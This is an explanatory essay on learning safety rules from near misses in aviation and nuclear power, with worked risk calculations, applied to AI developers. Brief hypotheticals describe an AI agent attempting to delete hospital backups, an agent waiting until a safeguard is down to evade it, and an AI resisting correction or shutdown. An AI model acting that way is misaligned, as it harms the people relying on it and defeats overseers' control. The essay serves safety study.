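# Learning safety rules for AI from near misses and other accident precursors

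## What is an accident precursor, and why would AI developers learn from one?

An accident precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a possible path to an accident. It can be a valve that sticks open in a power station, or an airliner that descends too early and misses a hill by luck. Airlines, nuclear regulators, chemical companies and hospitals collect such events because a fault that harms no one the first time may kill people if it happens again. These industries wrote many of their safety rules after people had died, and precursors offer a chance to write some rules earlier. This matters to developers of artificial intelligence (AI) because their most capable systems are new and they have few large accidents to learn from.

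### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On the morning of 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 flew into Mount Weather, Virginia, about 25 nautical miles northwest of Dulles airport near Washington. All 85 passengers and seven crew members died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air crashes, reconstructed the flight's last minutes in its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975).

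High crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington's National airport, so the flight diverted to Dulles. When it was about 44 nautical miles out, a controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 and gave no altitude limit. The captain told the crew that 1,800 feet was "the bottom", and the first officer started down at once. That figure came from the side view on the approach chart, which covered only the last few miles before the runway. The chart's overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a leg further out. The captain noticed the higher figure during the descent, discussed it with the crew and decided that it did not apply. The crew believed that no controller would clear them for an approach until they were past all the high ground, but the controller thought avoiding the ground was the crew's job.

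About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. They descended to 1,800 feet too soon, landed safely, and realised their mistake only when they reviewed the approach afterwards. They reported it through a programme their airline had started that January, which let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without fear of punishment. CALLBACK's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), an article in NASA's monthly air safety bulletin, identifies the airline as United.

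According to the NTSB, United investigated the report, contacted the Dulles tower and went through the approach with several of its own pilots, all of whom read the chart correctly. It decided that it did not need to change its procedures or recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. It sent its flight crews a notice warning that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own, but the notice did not go to TWA's crews. According to CALLBACK, the FAA also knew of the event, but aviation had no accepted way to pass such a warning to everyone who needed it. NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System began to fill that gap in 1976.

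Earlier, TWA itself and the US Air Force had also warned the FAA that pilots might take "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend without limit. In December 1970 the FAA sent its controllers a notice about the misunderstanding, promised to put the contents into later handbooks, and cancelled the notice the following June. The handbook in force in 1974 was still unclear, and the NTSB listed the FAA's slowness as a contributing factor in the crash. About half an hour before Flight 514 hit the mountain, another crew received a similar clearance with no altitude limit. They asked the controller for the minimum altitude, accepted radar guidance and landed safely.

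The FAA's history of the crash, *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, lists the safety changes made after people had died. Controllers had to include altitude limits in clearances for this kind of approach, and their radar system got an alarm for aircraft that strayed from a set altitude. Airlines had to fit a device that warns pilots when the ground is approaching too fast. The FAA credits that device and its successor with helping to cut the rate at which crews fly working aircraft into the ground from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million.

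The rule about altitude limits could have been written before the crash, because the United report already contained the ambiguous phrase, the misleading chart and the premature descent. In fairness to United, the company had only one odd event and a handful of pilots who could not reproduce the error.

### The vocabulary of near misses

Safety specialists use several overlapping terms for events like these, and the differences matter when someone decides which events to record and which to act on.

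| Term | Meaning | In the Dulles case |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | An event that does the serious harm a safety system exists to prevent | Flight 514 hits Mount Weather |
| Incident | Any unwanted event worth recording, whether or not it did harm | Both the United descent and the TWA crash |
| Near miss | An event that could have become an accident but did not, through luck or a remaining safeguard | The United descent |
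| Precursor | An event or condition that forms part of a possible path to an accident; near misses are one kind | The United descent, but also the ambiguous phrase and the chart |
| Leading indicator | A measurement meant to show rising risk before an accident happens | The share of approaches with a premature descent, had anyone counted |
| Safety rule | A procedure, limit or design requirement that people adopt to stop a kind of accident | Controllers must state an altitude limit |

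Laws sometimes define these terms differently. Under the US air regulations reproduced in eCFR's *§ 830.2 Definitions*, an accident requires death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. An incident is any *other* occurrence that affects or could affect safe operation, so an accident can never be an incident. The failure of a single engine does not count as substantial damage, so if nobody is hurt and only that engine is damaged, the event is an incident.

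"Precursor" is the hardest of these terms to define. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) defines precursors broadly as "the conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents". This covers failed pumps, human errors and earthquakes. The definition came from a committee of people from aviation, nuclear power, chemicals, aerospace and health care. The committee distinguished precursors from general background factors, such as an organisation's culture, which can make accidents more likely without being a step in any particular one.

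*Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004), a chapter of the same volume, treats a precursor as a situation with some but not all of the ingredients of something worse. A precursor is a near miss if the missing ingredient was minor or if whatever prevented the harm was flimsy. In one of the chapter's examples, a steam pipe burst at the Millstone nuclear plant in the 1990s and injured nobody because the workers happened to be at lunch. The descents at Dulles were about as close. Flight 514 hit the slope at roughly 1,670 feet, about 130 feet below the altitude its crew was aiming for. The NTSB attributed the shortfall to turbulence and the first officer's flying. The high ground in the area reached almost 1,800 feet, so even a crew that held its altitude perfectly had very little clearance.

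The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a much narrower definition, based on the risk of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down. For each event that looks serious enough, its analysts estimate a conditional accident probability, the chance of an accident given that the precursor has occurred. If equipment was broken for a while but nothing else went wrong, they estimate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over that period. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the minimum for a precursor at one in a million. An event at or above one in a thousand is a "significant precursor", and the agency reports it to Congress. The NRC therefore excludes many faults that the Academy's committee would call precursors, because they fall below one in a million.

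The NRC describes this programme as its response to two recommendations. In 1978 a review group urged the NRC to analyse potentially significant precursors as they appeared. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the inquiry into the accident called for systematic study of operating experience across the whole industry.

AI developers could not adopt the nuclear definition unchanged, because it relies on a numerical model of the whole plant to calculate how likely an accident is once a part has failed. The National Academy of Engineering noted that it may be impossible to define precisely which precursors people should report when a technology is new or immature, or when no quantitative risk analysis exists. General-purpose AI fits that description well, so the broad definition is the realistic starting point.

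Corcoran argues that disasters which seem to come from nowhere are really disasters whose precursors nobody recognised. With a loose enough definition of a precursor, that is bound to be true, since every accident has some antecedents, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone could have picked them out at the time. Before the Concorde supersonic airliner's fatal crash, its operators had records of about half a dozen takeoffs with burst tyres, debris on the runway or both, but Corcoran notes that they apparently never concluded from these that debris could destroy an aircraft. But the National Academy of Engineering warns that once an accident has happened, people tend to believe that anyone watching should have seen it coming.

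### What an organisation gains from studying precursors

Drawing on earlier work by the safety researcher Tjerk van der Schaaf and colleagues, the National Academy of Engineering names three benefits of learning from accident precursors: modelling, monitoring and mindfulness.

Modelling means finding out how a system can fail. A precursor may reveal a route to an accident that no engineer had imagined, which engineers can then add to their risk model. It can also correct a mistake in the model. Engineers often assume that two failures are independent, for instance, but if the two keep occurring together in precursor records, the assumption is wrong and the true risk is probably higher than the model's estimate. A precursor can be easier to study than an accident, because a bad enough accident destroys the evidence. In the Dulles case, the United captain could explain what he had taken the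 clearance to mean, whereas investigators had to infer the TWA captain's reasoning from a cockpit recording.

Monitoring safety requires many events of a similar kind, so United's single report could reveal a failure but not a trend. Accidents in a well-run industry are so rare that a company can go years without one and learn nothing about whether it is getting safer. Precursors are usually far more common, so their frequency can reveal a trend and show whether a new safety measure is working. However, a rising count may only mean that staff have become more willing to report.

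The committee thought mindfulness was perhaps the most important of the three, though it supported this more with argument than with measurement. Where accidents are rare, people grow complacent, and regular news of close calls reminds them what can go wrong, as United's notice did for its pilots. Such news may also make people more willing to talk about hazards.

The committee adds that near misses are especially valuable to organisations that have never had a major accident. It borrows the phrase "small histories" to describe them, because they show parts of what an accident would be like without one happening. This part of the argument applies most directly to AI.

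### Precursors in AI

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model is a trained program that takes in text or images and produces text, computer code or other output. Developers turn a model into an AI agent by letting it take actions, such as running programs, searching the web, editing files or sending messages. An agent receives a goal and takes many steps towards it with little supervision. A chatbot's bad answer usually causes harm only if a person acts on it, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. This also means that a safeguard can catch an agent while it is attempting something harmful.

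Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to free some disk space, and the agent tries to delete the backups of patient records, but a permission check blocks it. The attempt is a near miss. If the permission check was the only safeguard for the backups, the reliance on a single safeguard was already a precursor before the agent did anything. The number of blocked deletions per thousand tasks could serve as a leading indicator, and a safety rule might require a second person to approve any deletion of backups.

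Developers can also learn from evaluations, a source of information that airlines mostly lack. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, usually before release. Developers can deliberately put a model in a dangerous-looking situation and watch what it does. If a model can break into a simulated company network, the result may reveal a condition that forms part of a path to a real accident, even though the test itself was not a near miss.

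Shrishak, a technology policy researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, made the case for an AI near-miss system in 2023. AI systems already harm people, for example through discrimination and manipulation, and the public learns of it mainly from the press. Catalogues of AI incidents draw on the same press reports. Shrishak objects that this does nothing to prevent incidents, and proposes giving those who build and deploy AI reasons to share their near misses through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive scheme modelled on aviation's. The argument is persuasive for near misses. A journalist can find a person whom an AI system has harmed, but when a permission check inside a company blocks an action, there is no victim to interview. Unless the company reports the near miss, the lesson stays inside the company, as United's did.

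Some people fear that AI developers could not rely on learning from disasters, as aviation once learned from crashes. After Flight 514 crashed, the FAA, the airlines and the travelling public were all still there to apply the lesson. These people worry about an AI system that outdoes humans at planning, persuasion and hacking, pursues an aim its developers never intended, and stops them from correcting it or shutting it down. If humanity permanently lost control of such a system, or died out because of it, the accident would be irrecoverable, because nobody could restore what was lost or write a rule for next time. If the first serious AI accident could be of this kind, any rule against it would have to come from an earlier, less harmful event, or from reasoning and tests alone.

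## How do engineers calculate how close an event came to an accident?

An organisation that collects thousands of event reports needs a way to pick out the few that nearly became accidents. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has done this since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which estimates each serious event's chance of leading to core damage. In *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, Sattison (2004), who helped to build the programme's risk models, credits it with pioneering the field. The NRC still publishes results every year, most recently in the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

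To calculate how likely an event was to become an accident, NRC analysts treat whatever failed as failed, but allow for the chance that whatever worked could have failed too. Lochbaum (2015), in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, illustrates this with a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables beneath the control room. The fire burned for more than six hours and disabled all the emergency core cooling on one reactor. Workers fetched cable from the warehouse, rigged up temporary power to ordinary pumps and got enough water to the core. But no rule required the warehouse to stock that cable, and a single mistake could have used up the little time they had. The analysts put the chance of core damage at about 0.4.

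### From an event report to a probability

The process starts with plant operators, whom federal regulations require to tell the NRC whenever a plant departs from the basis of its licence or a safety function fails or degrades. NRC inspectors stationed permanently at every plant can readily notice an unreported event, and the penalties for not reporting are severe. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute".

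Staff at the Idaho National Laboratory then compare each report with a checklist. They keep an event if, for example, the reactor shut down with complications, the plant lost its outside power supply, or a safety system failed. They can also keep any other event that they judge, from experience, could have led to core damage. According to the NRC, this screening removes about 85% of reports.

An NRC analyst reviews the remaining events and can often dismiss one with a quick calculation that uses pessimistic assumptions. The analyst also looks for faults that overlapped in time. If a generator fails its monthly test, it may have been broken since the last successful test. If mechanics had the plant's other generator out of service for five days of that month, the plant may have had no backup power then, although neither outage looks alarming alone. Analysts miss some overlaps because they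 look back no more than a year and because operators do not usually have to report the failure of one part when a duplicate was available.

For the remaining events, the analyst uses an event tree, a diagram that starts with a disturbance, such as the loss of outside power, and splits at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. Each path ends in either a safe reactor or core damage. Separate diagrams, called fault trees, break down the failure of each safeguard into failures of pumps, valves, switches and people. The NRC has a computer model of this kind for each plant. The analyst changes the model to match the event, calculates the risk as if the crew could repair nothing, and then accounts for the chance that they would have repaired something in time.

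The answer takes one of two forms:

- **Conditional core damage probability** is the nuclear industry's version of the conditional accident probability. Analysts calculate it when something disturbed the plant, such as a reactor shutdown or a loss of outside power, and they take into account any equipment that was already broken.
- **Increase in core damage probability** is the extra risk from equipment that was broken while nothing disturbed the plant.

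If a reactor shuts down while equipment is broken, the analyst calculates both probabilities and uses the higher. The analyst then compares the result with the NRC's thresholds of one in a million for a precursor and one in 1,000 for a significant precursor. For disturbances, the NRC raises the precursor threshold at some plants to avoid spending time on shutdowns that pose little danger by that plant's standards. In March 2024, for example, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut off part of its outside power. The NRC's analysts calculated a six-in-a-million chance of core damage. They did not count the fire as a precursor because Waterford's threshold for disturbances was 18 in a million.

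A second analyst and a branch chief check every result, and a more senior manager also checks those above the threshold. The plant's operator then has 30 days to comment on the assumptions before the NRC publishes the analysis.

### A worked example

Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power. It needs electricity to cool the core, so two diesel generators should start. Each has a 0.05 chance of failing independently, and there is a 0.005 chance that a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, stops both. If both fail, the crew has a 0.1 chance of failing to restore power before the core overheats. The event tree has three outcomes.

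| What happens after outside power is lost | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator runs | 0.9925 | Safe |
| Both generators fail, but the crew restores power in time | 0.00675 | Safe |
| Both generators fail and the crew does not restore power in time | 0.00075 | Core damage |

The last line is the conditional core damage probability:

(0.05 × 0.05 + 0.005) × 0.1 = 0.00075

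This is 7.5 in 10,000, which makes the event a precursor but not quite a significant one. The shared cause contributes two-thirds of the risk. An analyst who assumed that the generators always fail independently would have calculated only 2.5 in 10,000.

Suppose instead that one generator was already taken apart for repair when the outside power failed. Only the other one has to fail, so the probability is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 5 in 1,000. (Including the shared cause would raise it to 5.5 in 1,000.) This makes the event a significant precursor. Yet the crew might have noticed little difference, because in both cases a generator started and the pumps kept running.

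Finally, suppose that one generator was broken for three months but the outside power never failed. If this plant loses outside power about once in 25 years, the chance of losing it during those three months was about 0.01. With the generator broken, the chance of core damage after such a loss was 0.005 instead of 0.00075. The fault still counts as a precursor because it raised the probability of core damage by 0.01 × (0.005 − 0.00075), or about 4 in 100,000.

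### What the programme has found

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, applied an early version of this method to about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. They reviewed 529 in detail, identified 169 precursors, and used these to estimate that American reactors had suffered severe core damage 1.7 to 4.5 times per 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The NRC later described the report as controversial because this estimate was comparatively high. A sequel with the same main title, by Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984), revised the figure to 2.3.

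Most of the original estimate came from three events. Three Mile Island, where the core was damaged, accounted for about half. The other two were the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 event at Rancho Seco in California, where an instrument power supply failed, the remaining readings misled the operators, and a steam generator boiled dry. The NRC now lists conditional core damage probabilities of 0.4 for the fire and 0.3 for the Rancho Seco event. If Three Mile Island counts as 1 and made up half the total, the total was about 2, and the three events contributed 1.7, or roughly 85%.

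An estimate based on so few events is very uncertain. In a preface to the 1982 report, William Cottrell, who directed the centre that produced it, asked whether anyone could say if an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected every four years or every hundred. Cottrell thought the estimate might be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

For 1980 and 1981, Cottrell and colleagues screened about 8,400 reports and found 58 precursors. They estimated 0.16 core damage events per 1,000 reactor-years, about a fourteenth of the revised earlier figure. Precursors were about as common as before, but each was less dangerous on average. Cottrell and colleagues attribute this to more reliable systems, extra safeguards and fewer linked failures.

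Some of that improvement was probably real, because the NRC had ordered many changes after Three Mile Island. But if the three large events also made up about 85% of the revised figure, the remaining precursors of 1969–79 would account for only about 0.35 events per 1,000 reactor-years. That is roughly twice the later estimate, so the drop is much smaller without those three events. Even if nothing had improved, a rate of three very serious events in eleven years would leave a fair chance of none in the next two. Cottrell and colleagues treated the fall only as a sign of a downward trend.

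Recent numbers are much smaller. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports, of which 24 passed the initial screening. The agency counted ten precursors, two of them provisionally, and nine came from those reports. The tenth was a diesel generator at Waterford that failed a 24-hour test in October. The operator had issued no event report for it, but the NRC counted it because of an inspection finding. Six of the ten involved faults in emergency diesel generators or their supporting equipment, so the imaginary plant's problems are fairly typical.

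The NRC counted 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, its lowest total for any ten-year period. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of these two carried nearly 70 times as much risk as each of the others. The agency found no statistically significant rise in precursors and takes this as evidence that its oversight works. This is somewhat reassuring, but the number of precursors alone is a poor guide to how much danger there was, because one very bad event could outweigh a decade of minor ones.

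### Why the total can be wrong

Estimating the danger of one event is easier to defend than adding up many events to estimate how often accidents should occur. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, explain the logic of the sum. In principle, the expected number of core damage accidents comes from taking every possible starting event, multiplying the chance that it occurs by the chance that core damage follows, and adding the results. Nobody can be sure of listing every starting event. Analysts therefore use the precursors that actually occurred:

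core damage frequency ≈ sum of the precursors' conditional core damage probabilities ÷ reactor-years of operation

This sum can count the same danger more than once. Suppose a group of plants has only one safeguard, a backup generator that is out of order 5% of the time. Over 1,000 reactor-years, the plants lose outside power 100 times, so they should have about five accidents. An analyst can count the five accidents or score all 100 power losses at 0.05 each, and either method gives five. But an analyst who scores the five accidents at 1 and the other 95 power losses at 0.05 gets 9.75. Adding the periods when the generator was broken but outside power held contributes nearly five more, which brings the total to almost three times the true number.

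Wheatley and colleagues raise a similar objection to the score of 1 that the NRC gave Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open in that accident, but it might have closed. The same circumstances would not have produced core damage every time, so scoring the accident at 1 overstates the risk when analysts add that score to those of all the near misses.

The bias is harder to work out in practice, because real plants have more safeguards than the imaginary ones and the NRC leaves out events below its threshold. Statisticians including Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson proposed alternatives to the simple sum. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compared these alternatives on precursors from 1990 to 1993 to address the persistent question of how much the sum's upward bias mattered.

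Failures that depend on one another are hard to estimate. In the worked example, most of the risk came from the shared cause, yet joint failures are so rare that engineers have little data on them. *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data* (Bier and Yi, 1995) addresses this with Bayesian statistics, in which analysts start with a range of plausible values and adjust it as evidence arrives. For example, an engineer might start with a belief equivalent to having seen one joint failure in 200 attempts to start the generators. If the next 100 attempts include no joint failure, the estimate falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 300. If they include one, it rises to 2 in 300. This method therefore counts successes as evidence too, whereas a sum of near misses can only increase.

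This approach is weak when events are rare, because the estimate then depends heavily on the starting belief. An engineer whose starting belief was equivalent to having seen one joint failure in 20 attempts would still estimate 1 in 120 after the same 100 successes, two and a half times the first engineer's figure. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) treats the starting values as uncertain too, to make such estimates more consistent. It demonstrates the method on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig accident.

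Dependence can also make an estimate too low. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, criticise the models engineers use to predict core damage. These models typically multiply the rate of disturbances by the average share of time that the plant's protections are down. This is correct only if disturbances are equally likely whether or not the protections are down. If they are more likely when the protections are down, the true frequency is higher by the covariance, which measures how far disturbances and weak protection tend to coincide.

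Suppose a plant loses outside power 0.1 times a year on average, and its only generator is unavailable 5% of the time. Multiplying these averages gives 0.005 accidents a year. But suppose that in the winter half of the year it loses power at a rate of 0.18 a year and the generator is unavailable 9% of the time, while in the summer half the figures are 0.02 and 1%. The averages are the same, but the true rate is 0.0082 accidents a year, about 64% higher.

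Wortman and colleagues argue that this makes predictions of core damage too optimistic, and that regulators should stop using them. The covariance formula alone does not support so strong a conclusion. For instance, if operators schedule generator repairs for calm weather, disturbances and weak protection coincide less often than they would by chance, and the predictions are too pessimistic. The harder problem is that reactor records contain too little data to measure the effect, as the paper also argues.

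The models and the reporting rules have also changed, which makes it hard to compare one period with another. The NRC uses precursors to improve its models, so an event analysed with a newer model may receive a different score from an identical event ten years earlier. Sattison warns against reading overall risk trends from the programme's reports for this reason. Lochbaum notes that operators submitted 3,861 event reports in 1981 but only 370 in the 2013 financial year, mainly because the NRC stopped asking for many minor ones.

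The models also have gaps. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that its models missed 30% of American precursors between 2000 and 2010. Each of these events implies that earlier estimates left out a route to an accident. Wheatley and colleagues still think precursors show that risk fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They are more confident about trends than Sattison is, although they claim only rough accuracy for their estimates.

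The estimated risk of an accident can depend on which precursor engineers count. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004) describes a study of the tiles that protected the space shuttle from heat. Paté-Cornell and a student counted weakly bonded tiles as precursors and estimated that tile failure would destroy a shuttle about once in 1,000 flights. NASA thought this was too high and hired a contractor, who counted tiles that had come off in flight. Only one had come off in 68 flights, and the estimate fell to one in 3,000. Then two more tiles came off, and the estimate returned to about one in 1,000. Lost tiles were closer to an accident than weakly bonded ones, but they were too rare to support a stable estimate.

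These problems distort a ranking of events less than an estimate of how often accidents will happen. If a model makes every loss of power look twice as dangerous as it is, analysts can still see that a plant with one working generator was closer to an accident than a plant with two. But an event with a low score can still deserve attention. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as one did at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The NRC gives the Davis-Besse event a probability of only 1 in 1,000, lower than dozens of others on its list.

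Lochbaum doubts that the calculations change anything, because by the time the NRC finishes one, operators and regulators have already found the problem and either fixed it or planned the repair. Lochbaum knew of no case in which a score had sped up or delayed a repair. The NRC does use the results to correct its models and inform Congress, but an AI developer that wanted to prevent the next accident would need answers sooner.

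### What the method requires, and what AI developers have

To calculate how close an event came to an accident, and to compare it fairly with others, analysts need nearly complete reporting and a model of how the system fails. Frontier AI developers have some of the reporting but very little of the failure model.

An AI agent acts through software, so its developer can record every command it issues and every action that a safeguard blocks. A developer could therefore know more about its near misses than a nuclear operator does. But AI companies have nothing like the NRC's resident inspectors to check that they report what those records contain. The Waterford generator shows why inspectors are useful even where the law on reporting is strict. Sattison adds that a reporting programme has to overcome companies' fear of repercussions and their wish to protect commercial secrets. It also has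 to keep its reporting rules consistent enough to allow comparisons between years.

A developer could already draw an event tree for a narrow kind of accident. For an agent that tries to delete a hospital's backups, the tree might branch on whether the permission check blocks the attempt, whether anyone notices in time and whether another copy exists. The developer can test the permission check thousands of times to learn how often it fails. The tree doesn't have to be very good at first. According to Sattison, the NRC's programme began with one set of trees for each of the two main reactor designs, and each set covered only four kinds of disturbance. Cottrell and colleagues estimated that, for 1980–81, about 47% of the risk at one of those designs came from sequences that did not easily fit the standard trees.

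However, nuclear engineers already knew that they had to keep the core from overheating and that a loss of cooling could make it overheat. Nobody has a similar understanding of how a highly capable AI system could cause a catastrophe. Developers also replace their models often, and a failure rate measured on one model may not hold for the next.

Failures are also likely to be more dependent on one another when AI agents are involved. A broken generator does not cause a storm, but an AI agent trying to get around its safeguards might wait until one of them is down, and a trick that defeats one safeguard may defeat the next. Dangerous attempts would then coincide with weak protection, so multiplying the average rate of attempts by the average failure rates of the safeguards would understate the risk, perhaps badly. Developers can use an event tree to decide which blocked actions to examine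 first, but they cannot yet justify a claim that a particular action had, say, a one in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe.

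## How does a near miss become a safety rule, and what stops it?

An organisation can rank its events by danger to decide where to look first, but a ranking prevents nothing by itself. To turn an event into a safety rule, people have to do six things:

1. Detect the event and record it.
2. Select it for investigation from among all the others.
3. Find out why it happened.
4. Work out what class of events it belongs to, so that the rule covers more than an exact repeat.
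5. Write the rule and get it to everyone who needs it.
6. Check that people follow the rule and that it works.

Carroll (2004), in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries*, describes a similar sequence at nuclear and chemical plants. A typical nuclear plant formally recorded more than 2,000 problems a year, 90% of which it would have ignored a decade earlier. Staff could investigate only a few of the recorded problems in depth.

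A plant can usually restart once someone has fixed the broken part, so staff may be tempted to skip the work of generalising. *The Opportunity of Precursors* (Bagian, 2004) gives an example from the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A patient was pinned against a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner because there were magnetic particles in the "sandbags" used to hold the patient still. The department had never received such a report, so the problem looked unimportant in its statistics. Its safety staff visited hospitals anyway and found that scanners often pulled pens and paper clips out of people's pockets, so a rule that only covered sandbags would have missed most of the danger. They then sent every hospital instructions for reducing the risk.

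### The rule that did not reach the operators

A well-known failure to turn a near miss into a rule began at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in September 1977. Babcock & Wilcox made the plant's reactor and the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Davis-Besse reactor's pressuriser, a tank partly filled with steam, kept the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. A relief valve on top of the tank stuck open, and coolant began to escape.

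As the pressure fell, emergency pumps started to inject water. But the water level in the pressuriser rose, because steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water into it. The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, since the system would then have no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure. They took the rising level to mean the reactor had plenty of water, and cut the emergency injection. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences.

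The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC investigated the event, so they had detected and selected it. Bert Dunn, who managed emergency cooling analysis at Babcock & Wilcox, completed the next two steps in February 1978, when he wrote to the company's licensing manager. Dunn argued in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (1978) that operators had to keep the injection at full flow until it could make up for the heat that the reactor was still producing. He wrote that it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core.

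Dunn proposed that operators should stop the injection only if the low-pressure emergency pumps had taken over and were running steadily, or if the system had returned to normal pressure and was no hotter than usual. This rule generalised well because it covered any small leak, whatever the cause, and would protect the core even if the operators never noticed that a valve was open.

The rule stalled inside Babcock & Wilcox, where, the Commission concluded, Dunn's warning "fell between the cracks". Staff who dealt with the company's customers worried that the rule would make operators fill the pressuriser, which their training told them to avoid. In August 1978 they asked another department to settle the question, but the company had still not sent its customers any instruction when the accident happened.

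In January 1978 an NRC official also pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, had analysed how the level could rise while the pressure fell, and that analysis went to Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee. According to the President's Commission, none of them notified the companies that ran the reactors.

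On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. A light in the control room went out because the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They saw the water level rise in the pressurizer and cut the injection of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Coolant escaped for more than two hours, and the metal casing failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had not reduced the injection.

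NRC staff were more cautious about whether Dunn's memo could have prevented the accident. They told one of the agency's commissioners that they could not be certain, but that a warning as explicit as Dunn's would have led them to take action that "may have prevented or mitigated" it. This assessment is a little generous to the agency, which had not acted on a less detailed warning from its own official.

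Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* includes the recollections of a shift supervisor from Davis-Besse. On the Saturday after the Three Mile Island accident, the supervisor saw a television report about it, realised that the relief valve had stuck open, and could not believe that the staff at Three Mile Island had not known about the earlier incident at Davis-Besse.

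As that article's title suggests, a new safety rule is difficult to adopt when it contradicts an existing one. Dunn's rule did, so somebody with authority over both rules had to decide which should take priority. Three people in three organisations understood the danger, but none of them could make that decision alone.

Aviation had a similar failure even after it set up a national system for collecting near misses. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s while following at the prescribed distance. The analysts could advise the FAA but could not change the distance. Their data did not reach the right officials, and the FAA took no corrective action until wake turbulence had caused several accidents.

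Tamuz contrasts this with a programme at American Airlines, where managers, the pilots' union and FAA staff examined reports together. They could retrain a pilot or rewrite a confusing procedure themselves. However, one airline sees so few examples of a rare event that each may look isolated, and it may miss a pattern that a national system can find.

A safety rule can also stall when investigators and their managers disagree. Carroll and colleagues studied investigation teams at nuclear plants and found that the teams wanted to trace deep causes, while managers wanted practical recommendations that would restore control. Managers sometimes weakened or refused recommendations because of the cost, and they thought the investigators were unrealistic. The investigators thought the managers were defensive.

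One chemical company tried a different division of labour after a furnace fire. Its investigators found that maintenance staff had changed how they cleaned the furnace's tubes without checking that the new method worked. Operators had also moved the hottest part of the furnace away from the sensors that should have warned them. The investigators' job was to explain this to the managers, who had to devise the solutions themselves, so they made no recommendations. The company then required staff to consider the wider effects of any proposed change to a process, a much broader rule than one about cleaning tubes.

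### Finding causes without a numerical model

Investigators can draw a fault tree without probabilities. For Davis-Besse, they could write "the core is uncovered" at the top. For that to happen, coolant must escape while the pumps inject too little to replace it. Coolant may escape through a stuck valve or a broken pipe, and injection may be too low because the pumps fail or operators cut the flow.

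Investigators then look for the smallest combinations of failures that lead to the event at the top of the tree. A cut in injection is enough when combined with either a stuck valve or a small broken pipe. Fixing the valve would therefore remove only some of the combinations, whereas Dunn's rule would remove every one in which operators cut injection too early. A fault tree is less helpful for explaining why trained operators would do this, because it represents their decision as one more failed part.

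NASA's accident precursor analysis is a method for generalizing from a single event to a class of events. Spacecraft fly too rarely to provide good failure statistics, so the analysis starts with anomalies, meaning anything that did not behave as expected. Analysts identify the mechanism behind an anomaly and imagine it acting under worse conditions, for example on a different component or at a more dangerous moment in the flight. If they find a plausible route to an accident, they treat the anomaly as a precursor and study it in detail. Dunn did much the same by asking what would have happened if Davis-Besse had been at full power.

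Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents happen when people and machines fail to keep a system within safe limits, even if every part works as designed. A controller, such as an operator or a computer, acts on the system and uses feedback to judge its condition. If the feedback is misleading, the controller may do something dangerous that seems sensible.

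Leveson's method for use before an event is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Then they ask when each control action would be unsafe:

- if the controller does not take it
- if the controller takes it at all
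- if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- if it stops too soon or goes on too long.

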